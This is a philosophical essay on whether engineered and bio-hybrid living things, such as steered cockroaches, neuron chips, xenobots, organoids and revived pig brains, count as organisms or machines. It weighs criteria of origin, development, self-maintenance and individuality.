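On the standard definition, embryos from in vitro fertilisation (IVF) come uncomfortably close to being artefacts. Technicians intentionally handle and combine the egg and sperm, and the parents want a child. Deplazes and Huppenbauer answer that a natural design still controls the embryo, so it is no more artificial than one conceived in the usual way. Katz (1993), in *Artefacts and Functions*, describes artefacts as always the result of human "intention and design". In ordinary IVF, people intend there to be a child, but nobody designs the child.

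Siipi (2003), in *Artefacts and Living Artefacts*, builds that difference into a definition. A carpenter brings a chair into existence by giving wood the properties of a chair, so making it and shaping it are a single activity. Parents may intend to have a baby and later teach it a language, but these are separate activities. Siipi therefore proposes that a thing is an artefact if:

- someone intentionally brought it into existence by intentionally causing it to have certain properties; and
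- those properties gave it new functions, which its raw materials did not have.

Siipi's test distinguishes genetically modified organisms by whether they have a new function for people. The "oncomouse", which scientists engineered to develop tumours for cancer research, has one and is therefore an artefact. A sheep with an added mouse gene that thickens its wool is not an artefact, because people already kept sheep for wool. Similarly, maize modified to lower the eater's cholesterol is an artefact, but maize modified to resist pests is not. The genetic changes in each pair could be equally large, but the organisms differ in how people use them, so the test is no longer purely about origin.

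The definition also leaves it unclear whether the wired cockroach is an artefact. Siipi says that ringing a bird does not make it an artefact, and the wires could be a more elaborate ring. But she also counts anything that people can turn into something else as raw material. If the steerable insect is a new kind of thing, made from a cockroach and given the new function of drug delivery, then it is an artefact. We can't use the definition to choose between these descriptions, because to apply it we must already know whether the engineer made something new or changed something old.

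These puzzles are easier to handle if we ask about the origin of each feature instead of the whole animal. In the fruit flies that jump when a laser flashes, scientists added the light-operated trigger to the neurons, but the escape response evolved. On the neuron chip, people chose the number of cells and where to put the electrodes, but they did not design the neurons' ability to fire. The cells also descend from those of a human donor, so even a clear case of a living machine has a partly natural origin.

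Deplazes and Huppenbauer also ask whether a synthetic cell's descendants would still have an artificial origin if they reproduced and evolved for long enough. This approach can resolve the puzzle. The descendants' existence would still trace back to the laboratory, but new features that arose by mutation and selection would not.

### Growing and being assembled

The living part of the CL1 develops, as a cockroach does, which weakens the seemingly more promising contrast between cockroaches that grow and chips that come from factories. The CL1's neurons mature from stem cells, send out fibres, form connections that nobody specified, and die within months. The factory assembles the hardware around them.

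Neural organoids do not fit clearly on either side. In 2013 Madeline Lancaster, Jürgen Knoblich and colleagues in Vienna described a method for growing them. The researchers let human stem cells gather into clumps, moved the clumps into a medium that favours nerve tissue, embedded them in droplets of gel and kept them circulating in a spinning vessel. The tissue formed several brain-like regions without anyone positioning individual cells. Some organoids included retina-like tissue, and the layout varied from one organoid to the next. People started the process and chose the conditions, but the organoids' internal arrangement came largely from the cells.

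Blackiston sculpted the first xenobots by hand, whereas later ones formed by themselves. If the line between machines and organisms depended on whether a thing developed by itself, the sculpted xenobots would be machines and the self-forming ones organisms. It would be strange to draw a basic division there, since both kinds are small clusters of frog cells that a laboratory produced to see what they would do.

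People can also assemble an ordinary animal at the start of its life. Since the 1960s, embryologists have pushed pairs of early mouse embryos together and obtained single mice with four parents. Such a mouse was assembled and then grew in a womb, and it would be odd to deny that it is an organism. So a thing can be assembled and still be an organism, though growth alone doesn't make something an organism.

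A more careful version of the criterion would be whether a thing's form comes from a course of development that evolved to produce that form. A cockroach passes because its ancestors were cockroaches that developed in much the same way, and the four-parent mouse passes too. The culture on the chip fails because no ancestor of those cells lived as a flat layer of neurons on electrodes. A self-forming xenobot also fails, because frog development evolved to produce tadpoles, and an organoid passes only in part. This version sorts the cases better than the simple contrast between growth and assembly, but it again relies on history.

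### Two routes to the same body

The two-route example shows how much a body's history can matter. One laboratory makes the small walking body by replacing parts of a living cockroach, and the other builds it from cultured cells and manufactured parts. Suppose the two bodies match exactly when compared, with the same types of cell in the same places, the same connections and chemistry, and the same electrical activity. Suppose also that both laboratories want the body for the same task.

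The two bodies are made of the same materials in the same proportions, and in the same surroundings they will age in the same way, apart from chance. They differ only in their past, because only the first includes remnants of an insect that hatched, moulted and walked about.

An examiner who received the bodies without labels could not tell which was which. Every scan, dissection or behavioural test responds to the body's present state. If A and B are in the same state, any such test must give the same result for both or, where chance plays a part, the same probability of each result. Better instruments would not help, because there is no difference to detect.

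Real objects are rarely like this. A body that began as a cockroach would probably have scars, worn joints and traces of learning, while cultured cells might carry mutations typical of cells grown in a dish. People often use such clues to infer where things came from. Houkes and Vermaas observe that someone who sees a wren over a deserted heath infers that a population of birds lives there, while someone who finds a working watch infers that a person made it and lost it. But scars and wear are only evidence of a history. If the second laboratory copied them too, the assembled body would still never have been part of a cockroach.

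A difference can be real even if nobody can detect it in the object. Two people could match cell for cell and have different parents. Siipi describes a meadow that a mining company destroys and conservationists then restore until it is physically identical to the original. She classifies the restored meadow as an artefact because of how it came to exist. Lynne Rudder Baker likewise holds that artefacts could not exist in a world without beings that have beliefs, desires and intentions. In *The Metaphysics of Malfunction* (2009), she insists that being an artefact is a property that things really have and not only a concept we apply to them.

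In the 2008 article *The Shrinking Difference Between Artifacts and Natural Objects*, Baker argued that artefacts' dependence on minds does not fundamentally set them apart from natural objects. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points to a similar conclusion. People who keep walking from the kitchen to the vegetable garden may wear a path without meaning to, while others may walk the same line in order to make one. Only the second path is an artefact on the standard definition, and the entry asks what purpose that distinction would serve.

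The two routes also overlap. Suppose the first laboratory separates the cockroach into loose cells and then builds the body from those. It started with an animal, but it seems to have assembled something from the animal's remains. The DishBrain team did much the same when it took cells from the brains of mouse embryos and spread them on chips. Many procedures fall between replacing one leg and separating every cell, so anyone using a historical criterion has to specify how much of the animal must stay together, and for how long, for the result to count as an alteration of that animal.

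History still explains a good deal. The first body has its leg muscles where they are because ancestral cockroaches with muscles there walked well enough to survive, while the second has them there because a technician copied a plan. Even though the muscles match, explaining their position requires knowing how each body came to be.

Origin also helps predict what a body will do when nobody has checked that it matches another, which is nearly always the case. An evolved animal probably has many capacities that its user has never noticed or needed. An assembled device is less likely to have capacities that its makers neither copied nor selected for, although living cells can surprise their makers, as the anthrobots did when neurons grew back beneath them. Once two bodies have been compared exactly, origin adds nothing to the prediction.

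Finally, a thing's history includes what happened to other beings in making it. The first laboratory cut up a living cockroach, whereas the second obtained cells from donors or cell lines. Those facts could matter a great deal in judging what the laboratories did, even if the two bodies have the same moral status.

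## Whose purposes it serves and whether it maintains itself

Purpose, the last of Deplazes and Huppenbauer's four contrasts, has the longest history in philosophy. A chair is for sitting on, which is an external purpose, an end that a designer or user gives to a thing. A cockroach's gut and legs help keep the cockroach itself alive. Staying alive is an internal purpose, an end that belongs to a thing because of how it maintains itself. On the traditional criterion, organisms have internal purposes and machines have only external ones.

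### Aristotle and Kant

Aristotle thought a full explanation of a thing could mention its matter, its form, what brought it about, and its end, or purpose. Moss and Nicholson (2011) credit him with founding the systematic study of organisms on the idea that their ends are part of nature. Coyne (2019), in *The Ethics and Ontology of Synthetic Biology*, uses the same idea to classify organisms that people design. He calls internal purposes "immanent" and external ones "transcendent", meaning only that they originate outside the thing that has them.

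Kant made the contrast more exact in 1790 by comparing a watch with a tree. The parts of a watch move one another but don't make one another. In a tree, the leaves make sugar that builds the roots, and the roots supply water that the leaves need to grow. Kant called something organized like the tree a "natural purpose". *Does Separating Intentionality From Mental Representation Imply Radical Enactivism?* gives his two conditions. The parts must be possible only through their relation to the whole, and they must form that whole by acting on one another reciprocally. A watch arguably meets the first, since its cogs exist for the sake of the watch, but it fails the second.

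According to *The Inexplicability of Kant's Naturzweck*, Kant thought that nobody could know whether organisms really have purposes, and that talk of purpose was only a guideline in the search for mechanical explanations. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* observes that recent philosophers who ground purpose in self-maintenance often cite him as a forerunner, although he denied that natural science could account for purpose at all. These philosophers therefore need their own argument that self-maintenance can ground purpose.

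### Jonas's argument from metabolism

The twentieth-century philosopher Hans Jonas offered one. As Coyne presents it, the argument starts with metabolism, the chemical activity by which a living thing takes in material, uses it and gets rid of waste:

1. Metabolism continually replaces an organism's matter. A stone, by contrast, simply is the matter it contains.
2. The organism's form outlasts that matter. It remains the same organism only because it keeps exchanging material, so its existence is an activity and not just an arrangement of stuff.
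3. This activity creates a boundary between the organism and everything else.
4. The organism doesn't depend on any particular piece of matter, but it always depends on getting more. Jonas called this condition "needful freedom".
5. Because it has needs, things outside it can be useful or harmful to it. Behaviour that obtains the useful things and avoids the harmful ones is purposive, whether or not the organism is conscious.

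A car needs petrol, oil and water to keep running, but Coyne argues that its fuel never becomes part of the car, whereas an animal rebuilds itself out of what it eats. Animals also burn much of their food for energy, so the contrast applies only to the part they build into their bodies. Replacing every part of a car over forty years would not make it self-maintaining either, because the owner and the mechanic would be doing the replacing.

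Coyne treats the thermostat similarly. It does not need the room to be warm and will go on existing if the room freezes, although its behaviour looks purposive because it detects the room's temperature and acts to change it.

Fire is a harder case because a candle flame keeps roughly the same shape while gas streams through it, and it goes out without fuel. Coyne says this exchange is not "in the service of" a persisting form, but that phrase assumes the purposiveness the argument is supposed to establish. Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, mention a more useful idea, the "closure of constraints", which lets us describe the difference between a flame and an organism without mentioning purpose. A constraint is a structure that channels a process, as a wick channels melted wax or an artery channels blood. The flame relies on a wick it did not make,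 whereas an animal's heart and lungs depend on each other and on the body that grew them, so the animal produces the structures that direct its own metabolism.

The step from need to purpose can be disputed. A biologist can explain why a bacterium swims towards sugar entirely through chemistry, and may see no reason to add that the bacterium has a purpose. Coyne answers that modern scientists exclude purpose as a rule of method and never discovered that it was absent from nature. He admits that he doesn't defend this position at length. Someone who rejects it can still use self-maintenance to classify things, because whether a system rebuilds its own parts is a factual question. Whether self-maintenance gives a system interests that matter morally is a separate question.

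### Nicholson's case that organisms are not machines

Nicholson (2013), in *Organisms*, uses the distinction to argue against the view, which goes back to Descartes, that an animal is simply a very intricate machine. He accepts that organisms and machines both transform energy into work and have different parts that operate together towards some end, but he thinks they differ in who benefits.

He borrows an example from the philosopher Peter McLaughlin. An elephant's heart pumps blood, which is good for the elephant. The pump in an air conditioner circulates coolant, which helps the air conditioner work, and that is good for its owner. The elephant's heart has a function, but the elephant as a whole does not need one.

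Organisms also control their parts to a degree that machines do not. In the 1940s the embryologist Gerhard Fankhauser produced newt embryos with extra sets of chromosomes, which gave them fewer but larger cells. A cross-section of a duct in the developing kidney normally contains three to five cells. In embryos with five sets of chromosomes, one to three cells stretched to form a duct of the same size. A house would not compensate in this way if its bricks were twice as large.

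Some machines regulate themselves, as a target-seeking torpedo does when it corrects its course. Early researchers in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, argued that if a mechanical dog behaved like a living one, both must be purposeful in the same way. Nicholson replies that similar behaviour can have very different causes. In the eighteenth century the engineer Jacques de Vaucanson exhibited a mechanical duck that ate grain and appeared to excrete it. An examination after his death showed that he had loaded the excrement beforehand.

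Nicholson thinks the important difference is that a torpedo still exists when switched off, whereas an organism has to keep working to exist. This is slightly too strong, because laboratories store nematode worms in liquid nitrogen, where their metabolism effectively stops, and some resume their lives after thawing. Coyne mentions dormant seeds and frozen microbes as the closest exceptions to his own version of the claim. It would be more accurate to say that an organism must either maintain itself or remain able to restart, and that at ordinary temperatures it soon loses this ability if it stops.

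### Self-maintenance and autopoiesis

A system maintains itself if it continually rebuilds the parts and processes it needs to exist. A bacterium does this by making new proteins as old ones break down. Replacing a part once does not count, and neither does repair by someone else, so a bicycle whose owner regularly changes the tyres does not maintain itself.

"Autopoiesis", from the Greek for self-production, is a stricter term that the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced in the early 1970s. *Cognition from life* gives their definition. A system is autopoietic if it is a network of processes that produce components, and if those components:

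- continually regenerate the network that produces them; and
- make the system a distinct unit in its surroundings.

The standard example is a single cell. Its enzymes (proteins that speed up chemical reactions) help make the fatty molecules of its outer membrane. The membrane keeps the enzymes together, which lets them keep making membrane. A car factory also produces components, but they become cars, not another car factory. The online compendium Encyclopaedia Autopoietica gives "allopoiesis" as the term for systems that produce something other than their own organisation. Coyne avoids the word "autopoiesis" because it suggests a self that exists before the organism and creates it.

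Neither property requires independence from the outside world. In the interview *Organisms or Machines?* (Jain, 2016), Nicholson says that being autonomous does not make an organism self-sufficient. Every organism has to exchange matter and energy with its surroundings, and it dies when the exchange stops.

Every living cell in a device satisfies both definitions, at least for a while. Applying the criterion only to cells would therefore make every living machine an organism, or at least a collection of organisms. The criterion is informative only if we also ask whether anything larger than a cell, such as the whole cluster or the whole device, maintains itself.

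| Case | What it renews | What comes from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Xenobot | The contents of its cells, and its outer shape after a wound | Yolk from the mother frog's egg |
| Neurons on the CL1 | Each cell's proteins and membrane, and many of the connections between cells | Nutrients, warmth, waste removal and all the hardware |
| Steered cockroach | Its whole body | Food, which it finds for itself, and the electronics |
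| Bacterium with a synthetic genome | The whole cell, including new copies of the genome | Nutrient broth and the original synthetic DNA |

The bacterium with Venter's synthetic genome is the easiest case because it grew, divided and made its own components, so it qualifies on either definition. Deplazes and Huppenbauer describe a more radical plan for a "chassis" bacterium with only the genes it needs under standard laboratory conditions. It could not survive in a pond, but that is no reason to call it a machine. A tapeworm is an organism, even though it has no gut and could not survive outside a host that digests its food.

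The cockroach also maintains itself. It digests, heals and moults without help from the wires. The operator only triggers a turning response that the insect would otherwise use to get around obstacles. The electronics do not maintain themselves, so it makes sense to describe the result as an organism with a device attached.

Xenobots are a less clear case. In Blackiston and colleagues' article, Kriegman calls them "self-powered, self-driving, self-repairing, self-replicating". *Wetware network-based AI* also lists regeneration among their abilities, and attributes their behaviour to self-organising processes rather than a program. A xenobot cannot eat, and the version with neurons dies after nine or ten days, but this alone doesn't rule out self-maintenance. Early frog embryos live on yolk as xenobots do, and adult mayflies never eat. Cells also use yolk as building material, not only as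 fuel. The stronger reason for doubt is that closing a wound shows that the cluster can restore its shape, but not that the cluster as a whole continually produces the cells it consists of. A xenobot therefore maintains itself in some respects and for a short time, more than any torpedo but less than a tadpole.

The neurons on the chip do worse because their performance in the game has no effect on whether they are fed, not because a pump feeds them. In a cockroach, neurons move the legs, the legs carry the animal to food, and the food keeps the neurons alive. On the chip, the life-support unit delivers nutrients regardless of what happens in the game, so hitting a ball or shooting a monster serves the experimenters' purposes and does nothing for the cells' survival. Mature neurons also do not divide, so the culture has little ability to replace those that die.

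An engineer could change the first of these facts by making the pump run only after a hit, so that the neurons' activity helped to keep them alive. In this respect the culture would resemble a laboratory rat that presses a lever for food, and nobody would call the rat a device. But the rat also uses the food to build its own tissue, fights infections and repairs its wounds. The culture's behaviour would affect its survival in only one way, through equipment that it could neither make nor repair.

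Varela also had a broader notion of autonomy, which might fit the culture better. *Chemical Systems for Wetware Artificial Life* explains that an autonomous system in this sense consists of processes that depend on one another but need not produce any material components. Spikes that set off further spikes could perhaps form such a system, though they would not build the tissue that carries them.

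Whether a thing maintains itself depends on how it is organised now, not on its origin. The two bodies in the two-route example are identical, so either both maintain themselves or neither does. Each is described as having some muscle, a cluster of neurons and a control chip but no gut, so probably neither maintains itself as a whole. This is a reason to say that the first laboratory began with an organism and ended with a device. It had removed too much of the cockroach for the rest to keep itself going, although there may have been no single cut at which this happened.

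### Coyne's scale of mixed purposes

Coyne concludes that selectively bred animals already have both internal and external purposes. A dairy cow organises and looks after itself, but farmers chose its ancestors for their milk, and this affects how its body works.

Genetically modified organisms are further along the same scale, because scientists chose changes to their genomes directly. Organisms that synthetic biologists make "top-down", by adding selected genetic material to existing cells, are further still. A cell that someone built "bottom-up" from proteins and other simple materials would be at the far end, because people would have designed almost all of its organisation and behaviour. Coyne still expects such a cell to age and mutate, so its descendants might do something the designer never intended.

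Coyne concludes that synthetic organisms differ in kind from both machines and natural organisms, but only in degree from genetically modified ones. These claims seem hard to reconcile. If a bred animal also has external purposes, and differs from a synthetic organism only in how far people have shaped it, then a dachshund should differ in kind from a wolf too. Coyne could accept that, but "difference in kind" would then mean little more than that people had once selected for some trait.

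The scale also combines how much of an organism's organisation people designed with how far they control its behaviour now, although the two can vary separately. Coyne counts a purpose as external when it originates outside the organism, so an organism's place on the scale depends largely on how much of it people designed, which is close to the question of origin. A heavily edited mouse that escapes and lives in a hedge would be far along the scale although it no longer serves anybody. A wild-caught cockroach that a person is steering through wires in its antennae would be near the natural end because nobody designed its body, so to describe it properly we need to state both how far it was designed and how far it is controlled.

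Coyne rejects John Basl and Ronald Sandler's view that natural selection gives organisms their purposes in much the same way that designers give artefacts theirs. If that view were right, the contrast between internal and external purposes would be much weaker.

### Does serving a user make something a machine?

Deplazes and Huppenbauer infer from synthetic biologists' naming habits that a product is a machine chiefly because it serves human ends. They expect later synthetic cells to serve human ends as well. Purpose gives odd results as a criterion for what a thing is. Suppose a university sends half of a cell culture to a drug company and keeps the other half for research. The company's cells would be machines and the university's would be organisms, although nothing in any cell had changed.

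A guide dog shows the problem more simply. Breeders chose its parents, trainers taught it to stop at kerbs, and it may spend most of its life helping one person get about. It serves human purposes about as fully as any animal does, but it is still an organism. It digests its own food, heals its own cuts, and goes on living after it retires. Nicholson concedes that people who use an organism give it functions it would not otherwise have. Those functions add to its internal purposes without replacing them.

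Much the same is true of engineered microbes. In the interview with Jain, Nicholson argues that bacteria that make chemicals for us are still working mainly for themselves, since they also make everything they need to stay alive. Porcar and Peretó (2016), in *Nature versus design*, describe bacteria and yeast that produce a precursor of the malaria drug artemisinin as efficient but "not exactly bio-machines", because nobody can fully predict their behaviour. They also report that industrial-scale fermentations often give unexpected results, partly because cells lose their plasmids, small rings of DNA that often carry the added genes. The likely explanation is that making the product uses up a cell's resources, so cells that stop making it can grow faster. This can happen without bacteria wanting anything, but it suggests that self-maintenance continues alongside the user's purpose and sometimes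 works against it.

Nicholson goes further and claims that we can exploit organisms only if our purposes do not conflict with their basic drive to survive. The oncomouse is a counterexample, because although it must live long enough to grow a tumour, the tumour that makes it useful to researchers also threatens its life. Coyne allows for something similar when he mentions an organism designed simply to die. Both would still be organisms, even though their external purposes oppose their internal ones.

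So whether a thing has an external purpose doesn't determine whether it is a machine or an organism. A clock that everyone has forgotten in an attic is still a machine. The traditional criterion works best when it depends only on whether a thing has internal purposes.

### Life support and self-repairing machines

This version of the criterion has to account for patients who cannot keep themselves alive. Someone on a ventilator depends on a machine to breathe, and someone with failed kidneys may depend on a dialysis machine to clean their blood, but neither becomes a device. The patient's body still works as a coordinated whole to replace its skin, fight infection and turn nutrients into tissue. The machine has taken over one task in a large system that otherwise maintains itself.

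The neurons on the chip depend on a life-support unit, just as the patient depends on a ventilator, so dependence alone can't separate them. They differ in how far they can maintain themselves. A patient who recovers can often live without the ventilator. The culture never had a body that could feed it, so no recovery could let it live without a pump. Some patients will never recover, but their bodies still do far more to maintain themselves than the culture does. Because self-maintenance comes in degrees, cases in which technology took over nearly all of it would be difficult.

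A machine might also gain the abilities that patients lose. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whom Deplazes and Huppenbauer quote, suggested that living machines would reproduce, find their own energy and to some extent repair themselves. A robotic vacuum cleaner can return to its charger, but only in a building that people have wired. A robot that replaced its own worn wheels would come closer to maintaining itself, but it would still need a factory to make the spares.

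Porcar and Peretó cite the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who described organisms as "closed to efficient causation", meaning that whatever builds and repairs an organism is itself a product of the organism. A robot that mined ore, refined it and made all its own parts, including the tools that make the parts, would have this property. What it took in would also become part of it, so Coyne's reply about the car would not apply. Nicholson tells Jain that he would have no problem calling such a system alive, despite its artificial origin.

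Soto and Sonnenschein doubt that an artificial system could do this. They argue that life is inseparable from the particular materials of organisms, and that a machine could not generate its own hardware. The second point is true of the machines we have, but it doesn't prove that a different kind is impossible. They also say that organisms, unlike flames, always come from earlier organisms. If that were a requirement for being alive, it would exclude a cell built from simple chemicals, however well it grew and divided, as well as the first living things on Earth, which had no parents.

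The robot would still differ from an animal in that it could work again after ten years switched off in a dry shed, whereas a cockroach that stopped metabolising at room temperature would soon be beyond repair. This matters to Nicholson's argument because he grounds an organism's internal purposes in its constant need to act in order to exist. But metal rusts and seals perish, so the robot would also decay if it never repaired itself, though it would have much longer to act than the cockroach. If a frozen nematode can pause its self-maintenance and remain an organism, a long pause seems a poor reason to exclude the robot.

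## Whether it is an individual, and whether the same individual survives the change

Another way to tell altered organisms from living machines is to ask whether the thing someone worked on survived the work. This test concerns a change, whereas self-maintenance concerns how a thing is organised at a given time. An engineer can modify a cockroach only if the cockroach exists before the work starts and still exists when it ends. Building a neuron chip creates something that was not there before.

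### Alteration and coming-to-be

In *On Generation and Corruption*, Aristotle distinguishes alteration from coming-to-be. In alteration, something perceptible persists and only its properties change. A healthy body that becomes ill is still the same body, and a round lump of bronze that becomes angular is still the same bronze. In coming-to-be, the thing changes as a whole, and nothing perceptible persists for the new properties to belong to. When water turns into air, to use one of his examples, one substance ceases to exist and another begins.

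The same event can count as both an alteration and the creation of something new, depending on how we describe it. If a musical man loses his musical ability, the man has only altered, but a musical man has ceased to exist and an unmusical man has come into existence. Likewise, the engineer altered a cockroach that already existed, but there was no steerable cockroach until the wires went in. Siipi's definition of an artefact left it unclear whether the engineer had made something new or changed something old. On Aristotle's account both descriptions are true, but "steerable cockroach" is only a name for the insect while it has its wires, just as "musical man" is a name for a man while he can play.

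Something new can be born as well as manufactured, as a puppy is, and nobody thinks a puppy is a machine. So we need to know whether the result is a whole organism as well as whether it existed before.

### Organism, part or collection

A biological individual is a living unit that biologists can count and follow over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Individuals* treats this as a wider category than "organism" and describes a framework in which every biological individual is an organism, a part of an organism or a group of organisms. A whale is an organism, a placenta is a part and a colony of bacteria is a group. A heart is alive, because it metabolises and repairs itself, but it is not an organism.

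Counting organisms can be hard. In the early 1990s, biologists studied a fungus in Michigan that they estimated to weigh more than ten tons. They found nearly the same genes throughout it and called it one of the largest organisms on Earth. Others doubt that it is a single individual. Historians who reviewed two centuries of writing on biological individuality found 23 criteria for it. Three accounts are especially useful here.

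The first is physiological. Pradeu, a philosopher of biology, complains that debate has focused almost entirely on evolution. On his account, a physiological individual is a whole whose parts share a metabolism and depend on one another. He adds that an organism's immune system marks its boundary. According to *Do concepts of individuality account for individuation practices*, this means that anything the immune system rejects is not part of the organism.

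On another account, an individual is something that goes through a life cycle, a series of stages, such as egg, caterpillar and moth, that begins again in its offspring. On a third account, an individual is something that natural selection can act on as a unit. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith says this requires a population whose members vary in their traits, pass those traits to their offspring, and differ in reproductive success because of them.

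These accounts can conflict. *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality* gives the example of a mule, which is clearly an organism but cannot reproduce and so does not evolve. *Two kinds of evolutionary individuals* suggests that several concepts of organism can coexist because they suit different research goals. The physiological account is probably the best guide to whether someone has altered an animal, since a mule with an implant is a modified organism even though it will never have offspring.

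A neural organoid does badly on all three criteria. Its cells signal to one another, but it has no heart, gut or kidneys, and its regions don't keep each other alive. It dies without producing another organoid, so it has no life cycle and no offspring for natural selection to favour. Joining several organoids doesn't change this. Undark's *As Brain Organoid Science Grows More Complex, So Do the Questions* describes how Annie Kathuria's laboratory at Johns Hopkins connected different kinds of organoid into a structure the size of a small blueberry, which she regards as a rudimentary model of a fetal brain. This structure has more regions but still depends on the laboratory for food.

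Undark compares an organoid to a broom closet or a stairwell, which nobody would mistake for a skyscraper. The comparison is fair as a description of architecture, but a stairwell is usually part of a building. An organoid in a dish resembles part of an organism, but it isn't part of one and has never been part of anybody's brain.

Xenobots are more integrated, since their cells stick together, move as a unit and close wounds. But Coghlan and Leins argue in *Living robots* that xenobots are "life-forms" and not organisms, mainly because they maintain themselves less extensively than organisms do. *Integrating Multicellular Systems* treats physiological integration as a matter of degree, which allows for borderline cases.

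The case for counting xenobots as individuals is weaker on the other two accounts. Some xenobots can gather loose cells into new ones, but on the theorist James Griesemer's view this is not reproduction, because parent and offspring share no material. A kind of selection did shape the first xenobots, but it acted on virtual bodies in a computer. A xenobot with neurons is also not an altered form of any particular frog, since its cells come from dozens of embryos.

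The rat with a human graft is plainly an organism, but it is harder to say whether the human tissue is part of it. On the physiological account it probably is, because rat blood vessels supply the graft and signals pass in both directions. The immune test does not help here, because the researchers chose rats that could not reject the graft, and the tissue may have survived only for that reason. The rat will not pass the human genes to its young, but a patient with a donated kidney will not pass on the donor's genes either, and most people would count the kidney as part of the patient.

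Some living things are neither machines nor organisms. A donor heart on its way to a hospital is alive, but it is not an organism and nobody assembled it as a device. The same is true of a skin graft, or an organoid that a researcher grows only to see how the cortex develops. Even in the CL1, the machine is the whole device, and it would be misleading to call the living neurons on it either a machine or an organism.

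### Which animal survives

Philosophers have mostly discussed survival in the case of people. Olson, a leading defender of animalism, asks what is necessary and sufficient for a person existing at one time and something existing at another to be one and the same thing. Animalism is the view that people are biological organisms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it may also include the claim that a person survives under exactly the conditions in which a human animal does. On that version, a person could outlive their mind if the body stayed alive.

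Jeff McMahan holds instead that each of us is an embodied mind, which lasts as long as enough of the brain remains able to support consciousness. If we extend both views to other species, an individual survives a change under animalism if the living animal does, and under McMahan's view if whatever is conscious in the animal does.

A steered insect remains the same individual whether identity depends on the living body or on the brain, because the wires leave its body alive and its brain largely intact. If cockroaches feel nothing, they have no mind that could survive, but the animal still does. The case of the grafted rat is nearly as clear, because the human tissue fills only part of one hemisphere and most of the original brain still works.

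Suppose, though, that surgeons could replace a rat's brain in a thousand small steps. Each time they remove a different piece, put in new neural tissue and wait for it to take over the old piece's work. After *n* steps, the share of the original brain that remains is

1 − *n*/1000.

After the last step it is zero, yet the rat has been eating and running about throughout.

An animalist can say that the rat survived, because its body never stopped living. A heart transplant doesn't end an animal's life, and perhaps replacing its brain wouldn't either. Tollefsen (2016) considers a reason to treat the brain differently. In his strictest sense, a part is irreplaceable only if the animal cannot live without it and no substitute is possible. A heart meets the first condition but not the second. If the brain meets both, the rat ceased to exist at some point, even though there was a living rat throughout.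 That is hard to accept if the new tissue did everything the old tissue did.

If survival depends on the brain, whether the individual survives depends on what counts as "the same brain". In a passage that Olson (2015) discusses, Derek Parfit requires that "enough of the same brain" cause the psychological continuity between a person now and a person later. If "enough" means at least half of the original tissue, the rat's mind survives step 500 and ends at step 501, although that step is no different from the others. If each stage only has to preserve nearly all of the previous one, the mind survives to the end. Living neurons replace most of their molecules over time, which gives some support to the second reading.

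The two views differ more clearly if the surgeons replace the whole brain at once with another rat's. The body stays alive, so an animalist can say that the first rat has a new organ. On McMahan's view, the first rat's mind was removed with its brain, and the body now has the other rat's mind.

The two-route example also involves gradual replacement. The laboratory that starts with a cockroach is at first altering an insect. If the final body no longer maintains itself as a whole, an animalist should say that the cockroach is dead and that the laboratory has used it to make something else. Both routes then end with a new thing, and "modified organism" describes only the early stages of the first route. If the remaining neurons were the cockroach's own and could support consciousness, McMahan's view would imply that its mind had survived in the first body, but that no earlier mind had survived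 in the second, even though the two bodies match exactly.

### Brains outside the body

The disagreement is sharpest when a brain continues to work without a body. Francescotti (2021) describes a brain that has been removed but keeps the mental capacities that make someone a person. The same person seems to still be there, as what the philosopher Mark Johnston called a "remnant person".

Detached brains are awkward for animalism. If a detached brain is not an animal, the person it supports cannot be the original human animal, so the surgeon has created a new person just by cutting away the surrounding tissue. Olson (2016) adds that putting the brain into a new head would destroy that person. He admits that the problem has no really satisfying solution, but argues that animalism's main rival faces it too.

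One reply is that the detached brain is the original animal in a drastically reduced form. According to *Animals, Persons and Bioethics*, Olson and Peter van Inwagen, among others, think a human animal could survive being pared down to the size of its brain. *Animalism and Brains* approaches this conclusion in steps. The first is the loss of everything below the neck, which a person could surely survive, and even watch, if a machine pumped blood through the head. The next is the removal of the rest of the head, leaving only the brain.

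A brain kept alive by a pump does very little to maintain itself, while a xenobot can at least close its own wounds. An animalist who counts the brain as an organism but not the xenobot presumably has to appeal to history, since the brain continues a life that began in an ordinary body and the xenobot does not. But then a brain in the same state that was grown in a laboratory might not be an organism, because it would lack that history.

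Experiments on pigs have made parts of this case real. Vrselja, Daniele and colleagues (2019), in *Restoration of brain circulation and cellular functions hours postmortem*, restored some functions in the brains of pigs that had died at a slaughterhouse. The team used about 300 brains over the whole project, mostly to develop the method, and reported results from 32 that received the final treatment. The procedure was as follows:

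1. The researchers isolated each brain and its blood supply above the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem, which helps to control breathing and heartbeat.
2. Four hours after death, they connected its main arteries to a pump that imitated a pulse.
3. For six hours, the pump circulated a cell-free, oxygen-carrying fluid, which they warmed to body temperature. The fluid contained drugs that protect cells and others that block neurons' activity.

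*Evaluating the translational value of postmortem brain reperfusion technology* likens the equipment to a dialysis machine combined with a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body. The fluid it pumped reached the brains' small vessels, which widened in response to a drug. The brains used oxygen and glucose and gave off carbon dioxide. They had more intact neurons in the hippocampus, a region especially vulnerable to lack of oxygen, than untreated brains at the same time after death. The team recorded from individual neurons in slices of that region and found that the cells could fire and receive signals from one another.

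Electrodes on the surface of the whole brain, however, recorded a flat line throughout. Vrselja and colleagues never saw the organised activity that accompanies awareness or perception. Cutting the slices washed out the activity blockers, which may explain why single cells worked while the recording from the whole brain stayed flat. The team did not want to restore awareness and was ready to cool the brains or give anaesthetics if organised activity appeared.

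The experiment therefore restored living tissue but gave no evidence of a surviving mind. It also can't show that such a mind is impossible, because either the blockers or four hours without blood could have caused the flat recordings. In *Liver protects neuron viability and electrocortical activity in post-cardiac arrest brain injury*, Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested several delays. They supplied isolated pig brains with a fluid based on whole blood and added a working pig liver to the circuit. After about 14 minutes without circulation, all five brains regained alpha and beta waves, two rhythms that also occur in waking brains, and kept them for the full six hours. Five more did so after 50 minutes. After 240 minutes, the same delay as in 2019, no such waves appeared. The two methods differ too much for a firm conclusion, but this result suggests that the blockers were not the only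 reason for the flat recordings in 2019.

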